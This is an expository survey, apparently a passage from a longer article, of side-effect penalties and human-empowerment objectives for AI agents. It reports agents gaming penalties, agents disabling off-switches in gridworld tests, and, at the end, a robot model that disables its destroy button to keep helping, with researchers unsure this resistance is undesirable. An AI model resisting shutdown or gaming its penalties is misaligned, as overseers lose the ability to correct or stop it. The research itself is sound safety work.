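Researchers have tested this approach with several measures of influence. But the review by Lindner and colleagues lists no penalty that uses empowerment, transfer entropy or causal information flow, and none of the other papers on side effects described below reports an experiment with one, though such an experiment could exist elsewhere. Jaques and colleagues and Seitzer and colleagues ran experiments with causal information flow, but they used it as a reward.

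| Measure | Record as a side-effect penalty |
|---|---|
| Empowerment | Proposed in 2016, with objections; no experiment in these papers |
| Causal information flow | No proposal or experiment in these papers |
| Transfer entropy | No proposal or experiment in these papers |
| Loss of reachable states (relative reachability) | Run in small simulated worlds from 2018 |
| Change in the ability to pursue other goals (attainable utility preservation) | Run in small simulated worlds from 2019, and later in larger ones |

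### Penalising empowerment

Amodei and colleagues wanted to keep agents out of positions where they could easily do damage. For instance, they would prefer that a cleaning robot leave its water bucket outside when it enters a room of delicate electronic equipment, even if it has no plan to spill or use any water. Because empowerment measures an agent's potential influence, they suggested subtracting it from the reward, but they gave three reasons why the idea "as written would not quite work".

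Empowerment measures how precisely an agent can control its surroundings, which can differ greatly from how much it changes them. A button that cuts the power to a million houses gives an agent at most 1 bit of empowerment, the same as a desk lamp switch, because the agent can only press it or not. A harmless robot that can choose among 16 squares has 4 bits, so a penalty proportional to empowerment would be at least four times as large for the robot as for the agent that controls the power supply.

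The penalty can also be high when the agent's impact is low. As with the sensor that records every action, empowerment is as high as it can be if somebody writes down everything the agent does, even when those notes are the agent's only effect on the world.

The most serious objection is that the penalty can reward an agent for causing the damage it is meant to prevent, because destroying things can lower the agent's empowerment. Suppose a robot can move to any of four squares and can also choose whether to break a vase. It can reach 8 states, so its empowerment is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. After it breaks the vase, it can reach only 4 states, and its empowerment is 2 bits. The penalty falls from 3β to 2β in every later step, so a robot with 20 steps to go gains 20β by breaking the vase. If there are ten vases and the robot has time to break any combination of them, it gains ten times as much by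 breaking them all.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli object in *Conservative Agency* (2019) that empowerment is "inappropriately sensitive to the action encoding". The objection fails for duplicate actions, because nine buttons that ring the same bell have the same capacity as one, but it holds for how much the designer counts as a single action. On an open grid, a robot that can stay put or move one square per action has 2.32 bits of empowerment over one action. If the designer counts two moves as one action, the robot can reach 13 squares, which gives 3.70 bits. The penalty for one action rises by 59%, although the robot is the same.

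In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) replaces this objection with another, that empowerment is "discontinuously sensitive to the arbitrary choice of horizon". The penalty would therefore jump when the horizon becomes just long enough to include something new.

A designer could instead penalise only reductions in empowerment, compared with the agent doing nothing. The robot would then receive a penalty of 1 bit for breaking the vase. Krakovna and colleagues object that this misses some side effects, because an agent can lose some options and gain the same number of others. In their example, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer, and the agent replaces the sushi with a vase, which destroys the vase.

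Suppose again that the robot can move among four squares. If it had done nothing, the customer would have eaten the sushi and the robot could still choose whether to break the vase, so it could reach 8 states. After the swap, the vase is broken, but the robot can choose whether to throw away the sushi, so it can again reach 8 states. Empowerment is 3 bits in both cases, so the penalty is zero.

A penalty on all empowerment would also discourage abilities that the task requires. The designer could exclude the task's outcomes from the calculation, but would have to identify them in advance.

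*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small grid worlds for testing agents, including one for side effects. It repeats the objection that minimising empowerment creates perverse incentives, and suggests penalising only the "destructive" part of empowerment, such as the mutual information between the agent's actions and the information lost between the current state and a future one. The paper reports no test of this or any other information-based penalty.

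The experiments used two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, without any penalty. In the side-effects world, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can take a short path that pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck, or a longer path that lets it push the box back later. Both algorithms learned to ignore whether the box could be moved back. The result confirms that agents without a penalty cause side effects, but it doesn't provide evidence about empowerment.

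### Penalising causal information flow or transfer entropy

An agent can avoid a penalty on causal information flow or transfer entropy by behaving predictably, however much damage it does. This undermines the measures' apparent advantage over empowerment of depending on what the agent actually does.

Suppose a program earns 1 point for every hour it cuts the power to a town, and the power is off only when the program cuts it. The flow from its action to the power supply then equals the entropy of its choice. The table shows the average result per hour for β = 1.

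| Share of hours with a power cut | Task reward | Causal information flow | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 bits | 0 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.08 bits | −0.07 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1 bit | −0.50 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.08 bits | 0.91 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 bits | 1 |

The program does best if it cuts the power every hour, because an action that never varies has zero flow. Raising β doesn't change this, since it only lowers the score for cutting the power in some hours but not others.

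This problem arises whenever an agent can observe the complete state of its world, because at least one policy without random choices then earns the highest possible task reward. Such a policy has zero flow when the state is imposed, since the state leaves the agent only one action. That policy therefore remains best when the penalty is added. The penalty can only discourage random behaviour, including the exploration through which the agent learns.

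With nothing imposed, the flow is positive for an agent that responds to its surroundings, so the penalty favours rigid behaviour. The perfect heating program from earlier sections is penalised for 0.5 bits a night because it adapts the boiler to the weather. A program that runs the boiler every night is not penalised, although it overheats the rooms on mild nights.

Transfer entropy has the same weakness, and it also penalises correlation. It is zero for the program that runs the boiler exactly when the room is cold. But in the rain-driven river, a program that opens a useless gate when rain is forecast would be penalised for 0.53 bits an hour, and could avoid the penalty by ignoring the forecast.

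The underlying mistake is to compare the agent's actions with its own usual behaviour, because the usual behaviour may be the harmful part. Lindner and colleagues suggest instead comparing the probabilities of outcomes under the agent's actions with their probabilities under a fixed baseline, such as the agent doing nothing. They use probabilities because these average over details such as the weather, which any action eventually changes in a chaotic world. A comparison of two single courses of events would penalise every action for those changes.

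Relative entropy is one way to make this comparison. If the town's power would otherwise fail in one hour in a thousand, a program that is certain to cut it scores log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits, even if it does so every hour. But switching off a desk lamp that would otherwise be off just as rarely gets the same score, so the measure still ignores how much an outcome matters. It is also infinite if the program can cause an outcome that could not happen under the baseline. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no implementation of their idea.

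### Relative reachability

The penalties that researchers did build depend on which options the agent removes, not on how many bits it controls. Earlier methods penalised an agent for making it impossible to return to the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this penalty is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred. An agent that has to break one thing for its task would have no reason to spare the rest.

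Their alternative, relative reachability, is the average loss of access to all possible states:

d(s; s′) = (1/N) Σ_x max( R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0 ),

where s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state and N is the number of states. R(s; x) is how easily the agent can reach state x from s. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can get there at all and 0 otherwise. The discounted version gives lower values to states that take longer to reach.

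For the robot with four squares and one vase, breaking the vase removes 4 of 8 states, so the penalty is 0.5β. Relative reachability also penalises the sushi swap, which leaves empowerment unchanged. That example has 16 states (four squares, with the vase intact or broken and the sushi present or gone), and the swap removes access to the four in which the sushi is gone and the vase is intact. Gaining other states does not offset this loss, so the penalty is 0.25β.

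The result also depends on the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines, using a simple learning agent in several gridworlds. In the sushi world, a dish moves along a belt towards a customer, and the agent should leave it alone. In the vase world, the agent earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt. The box world comes from Leike and colleagues. The table shows the results for discounted relative reachability.

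| Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting state | Takes the customer's sushi off the belt | Saves the vase | Spares the box |
| Doing nothing from the start | Leaves the sushi | Saves the vase, then puts it back on the belt | Spares the box |
| Doing nothing instead of the latest action | Leaves the sushi | Saves the vase | Spares the box |

An agent that compares the world with its starting state tries to prevent all irreversible change, including a customer eating a meal, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference. The second baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing. In the vase world, the vase would have broken, so saving it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. The agent therefore collects its reward and then lets the vase break, which they call offsetting. The third baseline, stepwise inaction, avoids offsetting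 because it penalises the agent only once for each action.

Stepwise inaction needs a further correction for delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact a moment later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the breakage. The method therefore simulates two futures in which the agent does nothing more, one with its latest action and one without, and compares them.

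These results are less impressive than the table may suggest. An agent without any penalty pushed the box into the corner, but it scored 0.8 out of 1 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world, so the penalty caused the failures in those two worlds. For each penalty, the researchers also chose the β that gave the best score on a measure of safe performance hidden from the agent. A designer who had such a measure for a real task could simply use it as the reward.

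The exact method is also too slow for larger worlds, because it calculates how easily the agent can get from every state to every other. A room with 100 squares and ten breakable vases has 102,400 states, so there are about ten billion pairs of states.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals in addition to its task. It penalises any action that changes how well the agent could pursue them:

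total reward = task reward − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, nothing).

Here λ corresponds to β, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could still collect for auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s. Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, each worth 10 points if the agent does nothing, and one involves putting flowers in a vase. Breaking the vase reduces that goal's value to 0 and leaves the others unchanged. The total change is 10 out of 30, so with λ = 0.67 the agent loses 0.22 points.

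The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues included gains to discourage an agent from disabling its off-switch. When an agent is about to be switched off, disabling the switch increases its abilities compared with doing nothing, because it could pursue none of its goals after shutdown. A penalty on losses alone would permit this.

They tested the method in five gridworlds, with 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals. An agent passed if it avoided the side effect and completed its task when it could do both.

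| Side effect to avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | Attainable utility, losses only | Attainable utility, all changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Disabling the off-switch | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Saving a vase, then putting it back on the belt | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
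| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Relative reachability is used here with a baseline of doing nothing from the start. Turner and colleagues expect that it would also pass all five tests with a stepwise inaction baseline and a penalty on all changes, so they attribute their better results to these two choices. The more surprising finding is that random goals work at all. In the crate world, just five were enough, probably because a crate stuck in a corner gets in the way of many goals.

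The agents that passed every test could plan nine steps ahead with a perfect model of their world. A version that learned without a model still disabled the off-switch at the usual settings, because it underestimated the delayed effect of disabling it. With λ above 1, the agent never finished its task, because reaching the goal ended the episode and removed every other opportunity. Turner reports that the method later worked in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton, without reducing performance on the task.

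### Remaining problems and later versions

Stepwise inaction removes the incentive to undo good results, but also the incentive to repair damage. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door. After that, the vase breaks by default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door.

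They returned to the baseline of doing nothing from the start and rewarded the agent for staying able to complete possible future tasks that it could also have completed if it had done nothing. In a deterministic world, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability with that baseline. They also proved that in such a world the reward gives the agent no reason to interfere with events unrelated to its task.

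An exact version of the method caused no side effects in worlds with up to two movable boxes, but ran out of memory with three. A neural-network approximation could handle three boxes and caused an average of 1.04 side effects per attempt, compared with 3 for an agent without the extra reward. This reduction of about two-thirds is encouraging for research but not enough for a robot around people.

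Doing nothing is not always a safe baseline either. If a program driving a car on a motorway does nothing, the car will probably crash, and almost anything else the program might do looks harmless by comparison.

Lindner and colleagues also object that these penalties measure how large a change is, not whether it is bad. In their example, a program that runs a chemical plant is penalised for the mass of waste it releases, so it might choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen. Changing λ cannot solve this, because the reaction that produces oxygen gets the larger penalty at any positive λ.

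Researchers were still using the recipe in 2026, with other measures of harm. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts β times a rate of harm. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to language-model agents. It replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller models or simple rules. Each overseer scores the proposed action and a cautious alternative, such as doing nothing. The penalty is the sum of the differences between these two scores across all overseers.

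Their method also adjusts λ during use. After each action, λ changes by η(ℓ − α), where ℓ is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if not, α is the rate of harm the user accepts, and η is the step size. With η = 0.1 and α = 5%, one harmful action raises λ by 0.095 and each safe one lowers it by 0.005, so it takes 19 safe actions to cancel one harmful one. In tests on programming tasks and text-based games, the actual rates of harm closely matched the targets. This largely solves the problem of choosing the penalty's strength, provided somebody can recognise harm after each action and the cautious alternative is safe.

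### Rewarding empowerment for safety

Some researchers try to improve safety by rewarding empowerment instead of penalising it. *C-STEP* (Daubt and Redder, 2026) rewards a simulated robot for keeping its options open, because a robot that can still go in many directions is probably not about to crash.

They adapted empowerment to continuous movement without noise, for which it would normally be infinite. If one adds the same small amount of noise everywhere, differences in empowerment between states depend only on the volume of positions the robot can reach. Daubt and Redder therefore use the logarithm of this volume:

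total reward = task reward × log(c × V),

where V is the volume the robot could reach within a short time without a collision. To estimate V for a drone, the program simulates 150 possible flights of one second each and removes the region where flights end in collisions. The drone's speed matters as well as its position, since a drone flying fast towards a wall has few collision-free flights left. The constant c sets the degree of caution. The logarithm is negative when V is below 1/c, so a lower c makes the drone demand more free space.

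In 100 simulated courses, a drone with an ordinary navigation reward reached its goal 82 times. With the empowerment factor, it succeeded 89 times at c = 10, 92 times at c = 1 and 99 times at c = 0.5. The most cautious drone spent 86% less time within ten centimetres of an obstacle, but took 7.63 seconds instead of 6.56 to get past it. Daubt and Redder did not compare the method with other safety methods or test it on real drones.

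C-STEP works because a crash would both end the drone's options and damage its owner's property. In other settings, preserving an agent's options can conflict with its owner's interests. Krakovna and colleagues argue that an agent that maximises its empowerment would avoid irreversible damage but would also interfere with other people, for example by keeping the sushi from the customer. The table shows how three actions would change an agent's reward under each method, excluding any effect on its task.

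| Action | Penalty on empowerment | Reward for empowerment | Attainable utility preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a vase | Higher reward | Lower reward | Lower reward |
| Taking a key to more rooms | Lower reward | Higher reward | Lower reward |
| Preventing its own shutdown | Lower reward | Higher reward | Lower reward |

Attainable utility preservation discourages all three because it compares the agent's abilities with a baseline and penalises both increases and decreases. Rewarding or penalising empowerment encourages at least one of them, so no choice of β can make empowerment a good general penalty or reward.

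But even attainable utility preservation protects people only indirectly. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that both it and the future-task method preserve the agent's own options. Suppose a robot locks somebody in a storeroom and keeps the key. The robot can unlock the door at any time, so it loses almost no options and receives almost no penalty, although the person inside cannot leave.

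## Protecting people's ability to influence their surroundings

Suppose a person can walk to any of 16 rooms, and a robot then locks them in a storeroom. Their empowerment falls from 4 bits to 0, unless the robot opens the door when they knock. A penalty on changes in the robot's own options would miss this loss. A designer could instead subtract losses in the person's empowerment from the robot's reward, which would discourage it from taking influence away from people. Rewarding gains as well would give the robot a reason to help.

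### Human empowerment as an objective

In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) proposed that robots should maximise human empowerment. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws tell robots to protect people, obey them and preserve themselves. Salge and Polani doubted that robots could interpret words such as "harm", so they matched each law with a channel capacity. To protect a person, the robot maximises the capacity from that person's actions to their own sensors. To obey the person, it maximises the capacity from the person's actions to the robot's sensors, which keeps it where the person can influence it. To preserve itself, it maximises its own empowerment.

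In one simulation, a laser beam blocks a person's way but does not harm the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam and lets the person past, and low when the robot stands right next to the person, in the way. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would shield the person without any rule about lasers, but only if the person was close enough to pass the beam within the horizon.

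Salge and Polani consider these capacities an incomplete guide to ethical behaviour. A robot with a short horizon would oppose any restriction that limits people now but benefits them later, as environmental laws do. The designer also has to decide what the person can perceive, which determines which kinds of influence the robot protects. Weighting the capacities is also difficult. If human empowerment always came first, the robot would ignore the other capacities, because it could nearly always find some small gain for the person. Salge and Polani conjecture that a long enough horizon would solve this, since a robot has to listen to people and stay in working order to help them for years.

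*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) tested a simplified version with 20 people who played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. A computer copilot learned alongside each player and received a bonus for the variety of final states within the player's reach. The copilot learned to stabilise the craft without a hand-written rule. Players felt somewhat more in control with the bonus than without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Franzmeyer and colleagues (2022) used a similar measure to train agents that preserve another agent's choices. Myers and colleagues (2024) used contrastive networks to estimate how much a person's actions influence later states, and trained assistants to increase that influence, which does not require working out what the person wants.

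### Assistants that disempower bystanders

The experiments with assistants usually involved one assistant and one person. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) added a bystander. The experiments used 400 small generated grid worlds with walls and movable boxes, where a simulated user and bystander each walk to goals that keep changing. The assistant learns either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it.

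Yang and colleagues use a proxy for a person's empowerment, the mutual information between the person's next action, chosen uniformly at random, and their position three steps later, while everyone else moves at random. They count an assistant as disempowering the bystander if the bystander's total on this measure over an episode is lower than with an assistant that acts at random. The table shows how often this happened.

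| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The definition counts any reduction, however small. An assistant that helped and hindered the bystander equally often would score 50%, so the rates near 50% do not show a general tendency to harm bystanders, but the 96% rate does. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that obscured the user's goal, and froze the bystander to remove that noise. The other assistant already modelled the bystander as moving at random, so it had less reason to freeze the bystander.

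The worst cases show that an assistant can disempower someone without intending to. One assistant that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner behind a box, because the user's goal never appeared in that corner and moving the box did not help the user.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it in 110 further layouts. The ordinary empowerment-maximising assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In 52% of those 106, the new objective raised the bystander's empowerment, and in the rest it made no significant difference. It also significantly reduced the user's reward. The method requires a model of what every bystander can do, which is hard to obtain in a crowd, and somebody has to choose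 how much weight each person gets.

### Measuring power by goals

A sum of empowerments treats every bit as equally valuable, whatever the person can do with it. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed a measure that depends on goals instead. Its current form comes from *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026). A person's individual power is

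I = log₂ Σ_g C_g^ζ,

where the sum runs over a list of goals the person might have. C_g is the probability that the person would attain goal g if they pursued it, with a discount for delay. The robot does not need to know which goal the person actually has.

Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from axioms. For example, unattainable goals should add nothing, and a person's power in two unconnected situations should add up. Another axiom requires ζ to be greater than 1, so that reliable options count for more, and they suggest a value of 2. Suppose one person can choose between two certain outcomes, and another can choose between two coin tosses, each with two possible results that the other toss can't produce. The first person can reach two goals with a probability of 1, which gives 1 bit. The second can reach four goals with a probability of 1/2 each, and 4 × (1/2)² is 1, which gives 0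 bits. Empowerment is 1 bit for both, because the outcome always shows which option the person chose.

Heitzig and Potham combine the power of several people with the formula

P = −log₂ Σ_h 2^(−ξ I_h),

where I_h is the power of person h, and a higher ξ gives more protection to those with the least power. Suppose two people have 1 bit each, and a robot could take away one person's bit to raise the other's power to 10 bits. A sum would rise from 2 to 10 bits. With ξ = 1, P falls slightly, from 0 to −0.001 bits, and no gain for the other person, however large, could make up for the loss. Large enough gains for two other people could, so a designer who wants stronger protection needs a higher ξ. With ξ = 2, even unlimited gains for three others, who start with 1 bit each, are not enough.

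### From attaining goals to empowerment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved in November 2026 how goal attainment and empowerment are related:

floor ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment.

The floor depends on how likely the person is to attain their goals. Goal revelation is the mutual information between the person's goal and the trajectory, or how much an observer learns about the goal by watching what happens. Directed information is measured from the person's actions to the trajectory, using the person's actual behavior. Empowerment here is the closed-loop version over whole trajectories, described in the section on empowerment.

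Suppose a person in a hall wants to enter one of four rooms, and each room is equally likely to be the one they want. They press one of four door buttons and use a dial to set the hall lamp to one of eight brightness levels. The chosen door opens nine times in ten, and otherwise all the doors stay shut. The person does not care about the lamp and tosses a coin to choose between two of its settings.

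| Quantity | Bits | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 1.37 | From four goals and a 90% success rate |
| Goal revelation | 1.8 | The room reveals the goal's 2 bits nine times in ten |
| Directed information | 2.8 | 1.8 bits from the buttons and 1 bit from the lamp |
| Empowerment | 4.8 | 1.8 bits from the buttons and 3 bits from all eight lamp settings |

**Floor and goal revelation.** An observer can guess that the person wanted whichever goal they attained. This guess is right at least as often as the person succeeds. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how uncertain somebody can be if their guesses are wrong with probability e. They may be uncertain whether the guess is wrong, and if it is, which of the other N − 1 goals is the right one. Subtracting both from the initial uncertainty about N equally likely goals gives the floor:

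B = log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1), with e = 1 − 2^I / N,

where h(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e. The floor is set to 0 when the success rate is no better than guessing. With N = 4 and ζ = 1, individual power is log₂ 3.6, so e is 0.1 and B is 2 − 0.47 − 0.16, or 1.37 bits. Goal revelation is higher in this example because the observer can see when the doors stay shut, while Fano's inequality also allows for failures that look like successes. The proof requires that no trajectory attain two goals and that no goal be attained at the start.

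**Goal revelation and directed information.** The person's goal affects the world only through their actions, so somebody who knows the actions and the earlier states cannot predict the next state any better by also learning the goal. The directed information therefore equals goal revelation plus the influence of actions that the goal does not explain. That extra influence cannot be negative, and here it is the 1 bit from the coin-tossed lamp setting. If the person always acted the same way for the same goal and situation, the directed information would equal goal revelation.

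**Directed information and empowerment.** Empowerment is the maximum over all ways the person could behave, and their actual behaviour is one of them.

In the chain, the floor is below empowerment, but individual power itself need not be. Heitzig and Potham prove that individual power is at least as high as empowerment in a single decision where every outcome is a possible goal, ζ is 1, and the person chooses perfectly.

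### Influence over the wrong things

None of the inequalities holds in reverse. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a person who has three steps and wants to enter one of four rooms. The person also has a board with seven switches that are irrelevant to every goal. A robot can either connect the board and block the rooms, or disable the board and open the rooms.

| Robot's behaviour | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Chance of attaining the goal |
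|---|---|---|---|
| Connects the board and blocks the rooms | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0% |
| Opens the rooms and disables the board | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 100% |

With the board connected, the person can flip one of seven switches or wait at each of three steps, giving 8³ distinguishable trajectories, or 9 bits. With the rooms open, they can enter one of four rooms at one of the three steps, or not at all, giving 13 trajectories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore connect the board and leave them unable to reach any room. Adding switches or steps can make the difference in empowerment arbitrarily large.

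Maximising goal revelation fails in another way. Suppose a person wants one of two outcomes, and pressing the matching button brings it about nine times in ten. The trajectory reveals 0.9 bits about their goal. If somebody swaps the wires and the person presses the same buttons as before, they never get what they want, and the floor falls from 0.53 bits to 0. The trajectory still reveals 0.9 bits, because an observer who knows about the swap can infer the goal from the wrong outcome.

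Swapping the wires does not change the person's empowerment either, which is correct for a measure of what they could do, because they could press the other button if they knew about the swap. Their individual power falls because it depends on what they would actually do. Both measures are useful to a designer, since a person with high empowerment and low individual power may only need better labels.

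Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random worlds with 50 states each. In each state, a person chose once among eight actions with five possible outcomes, any of which could be the person's goal. The inequalities held in all 50,000 states. The floor averaged 0.27 bits, goal revelation 0.50 bits and empowerment 0.59 bits. The state with the highest empowerment also had the highest goal revelation in 57.8% of the worlds, and the state with the highest goal revelation also had the highest floor in 41.8%. Random picks would agree only 2% of the time, so the measures are related. But these worlds contained no useless switches or swapped wires, and agreement can disappear entirely in worlds that have them.

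A second floor on goal revelation uses data that a deployed system could log:

goal revelation ≥ p log₂(p / q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p) / (1 − q)).

Here p is how often people attain the goal they pursue, and q is the average number of goals a trajectory attains, divided by N. In the example with the hall, p is 0.9 and q is 0.9/4, which gives 1.50 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest using this floor to monitor how much power people keep, but not to train a system, because a system rewarded on the number could learn to distort it. The floor can mislead even when it is used only for monitoring. If everybody ended up in one of the four rooms but not the one they wanted, it would still be 0.42 bits. The success rate p is more informative, and the log already has to contain it.

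### What goal-based power requires

Individual power requires two things that empowerment does not: a list of possible goals and a model of how people pursue them.

With a model of people, a robot can allow for their mistakes. Suppose a person makes a mistake in one step out of ten, including when they confirm an order, and each step of delay reduces a goal's value by 1%. Under Heitzig and Potham's formula, the person's discounted probability of success is 0.89 if the robot obeys at once and 0.96 if it asks for confirmation once. Asking again lowers it slightly. A robot that maximised ordinary empowerment would gain nothing by asking, because channel capacity is calculated as if people could choose their actions perfectly.

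The results still depend on the formula's parameters. If people are more likely to choose wrongly when they have more options, the robot should offer about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, where β measures how reliably they choose. With β = 3 and the suggested ζ = 2, that is 19 options, and people would pick the one they want only 53% of the time. A designer who wants them to succeed more often needs a higher ζ.

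The list of goals matters even more, because individual power avoids favouring the useless switchboard only if the list leaves out the positions of the switches. Heitzig and Potham want the list to cover every state of the world, so that the robot protects whatever people might come to want. If every state counts as a separate goal, the person with the switchboard can reach 64 states in three steps, while the person with open rooms can reach only five. Without discounting, that gives 6 bits for the board and 2.32 bits for the rooms, so individual power also favours the board. A shorter list avoids this but leaves some wishes unprotected. For example, if it contains only the four rooms, the robot loses nothing by breaking the lamp. Somebody therefore still has to judge which differences matter to people, although both measures were supposed to make that judgement unnecessary.

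The experimental evidence for goal-based power is limited. In a small grid world, Heitzig and Potham trained a robot to increase the power of a person behind a locked door, with every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour, but not that it works better than empowerment, because unlocking the door also lets the person reach more squares.

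Both objectives can also give a robot a reason to resist shutdown. Salge and Polani expected self-preservation to follow from maximising human empowerment over a long horizon. Heitzig and Potham analyse a simple model of a helpful robot with a pause button and a destroy button, both of which it can disable. For most parameter values, the robot disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently end its help. It leaves the pause button working unless it expects people to press either button too often or considers its help too important to interrupt. Heitzig and Potham are not sure that this resistance is undesirable, since the robot resists only when doing so increases people's power overall. But the robot calculates that power with its own model of the world. If the model is wrong, people may have good reason to destroy the robot, and the same error could lead it to overestimate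 how much they need it.
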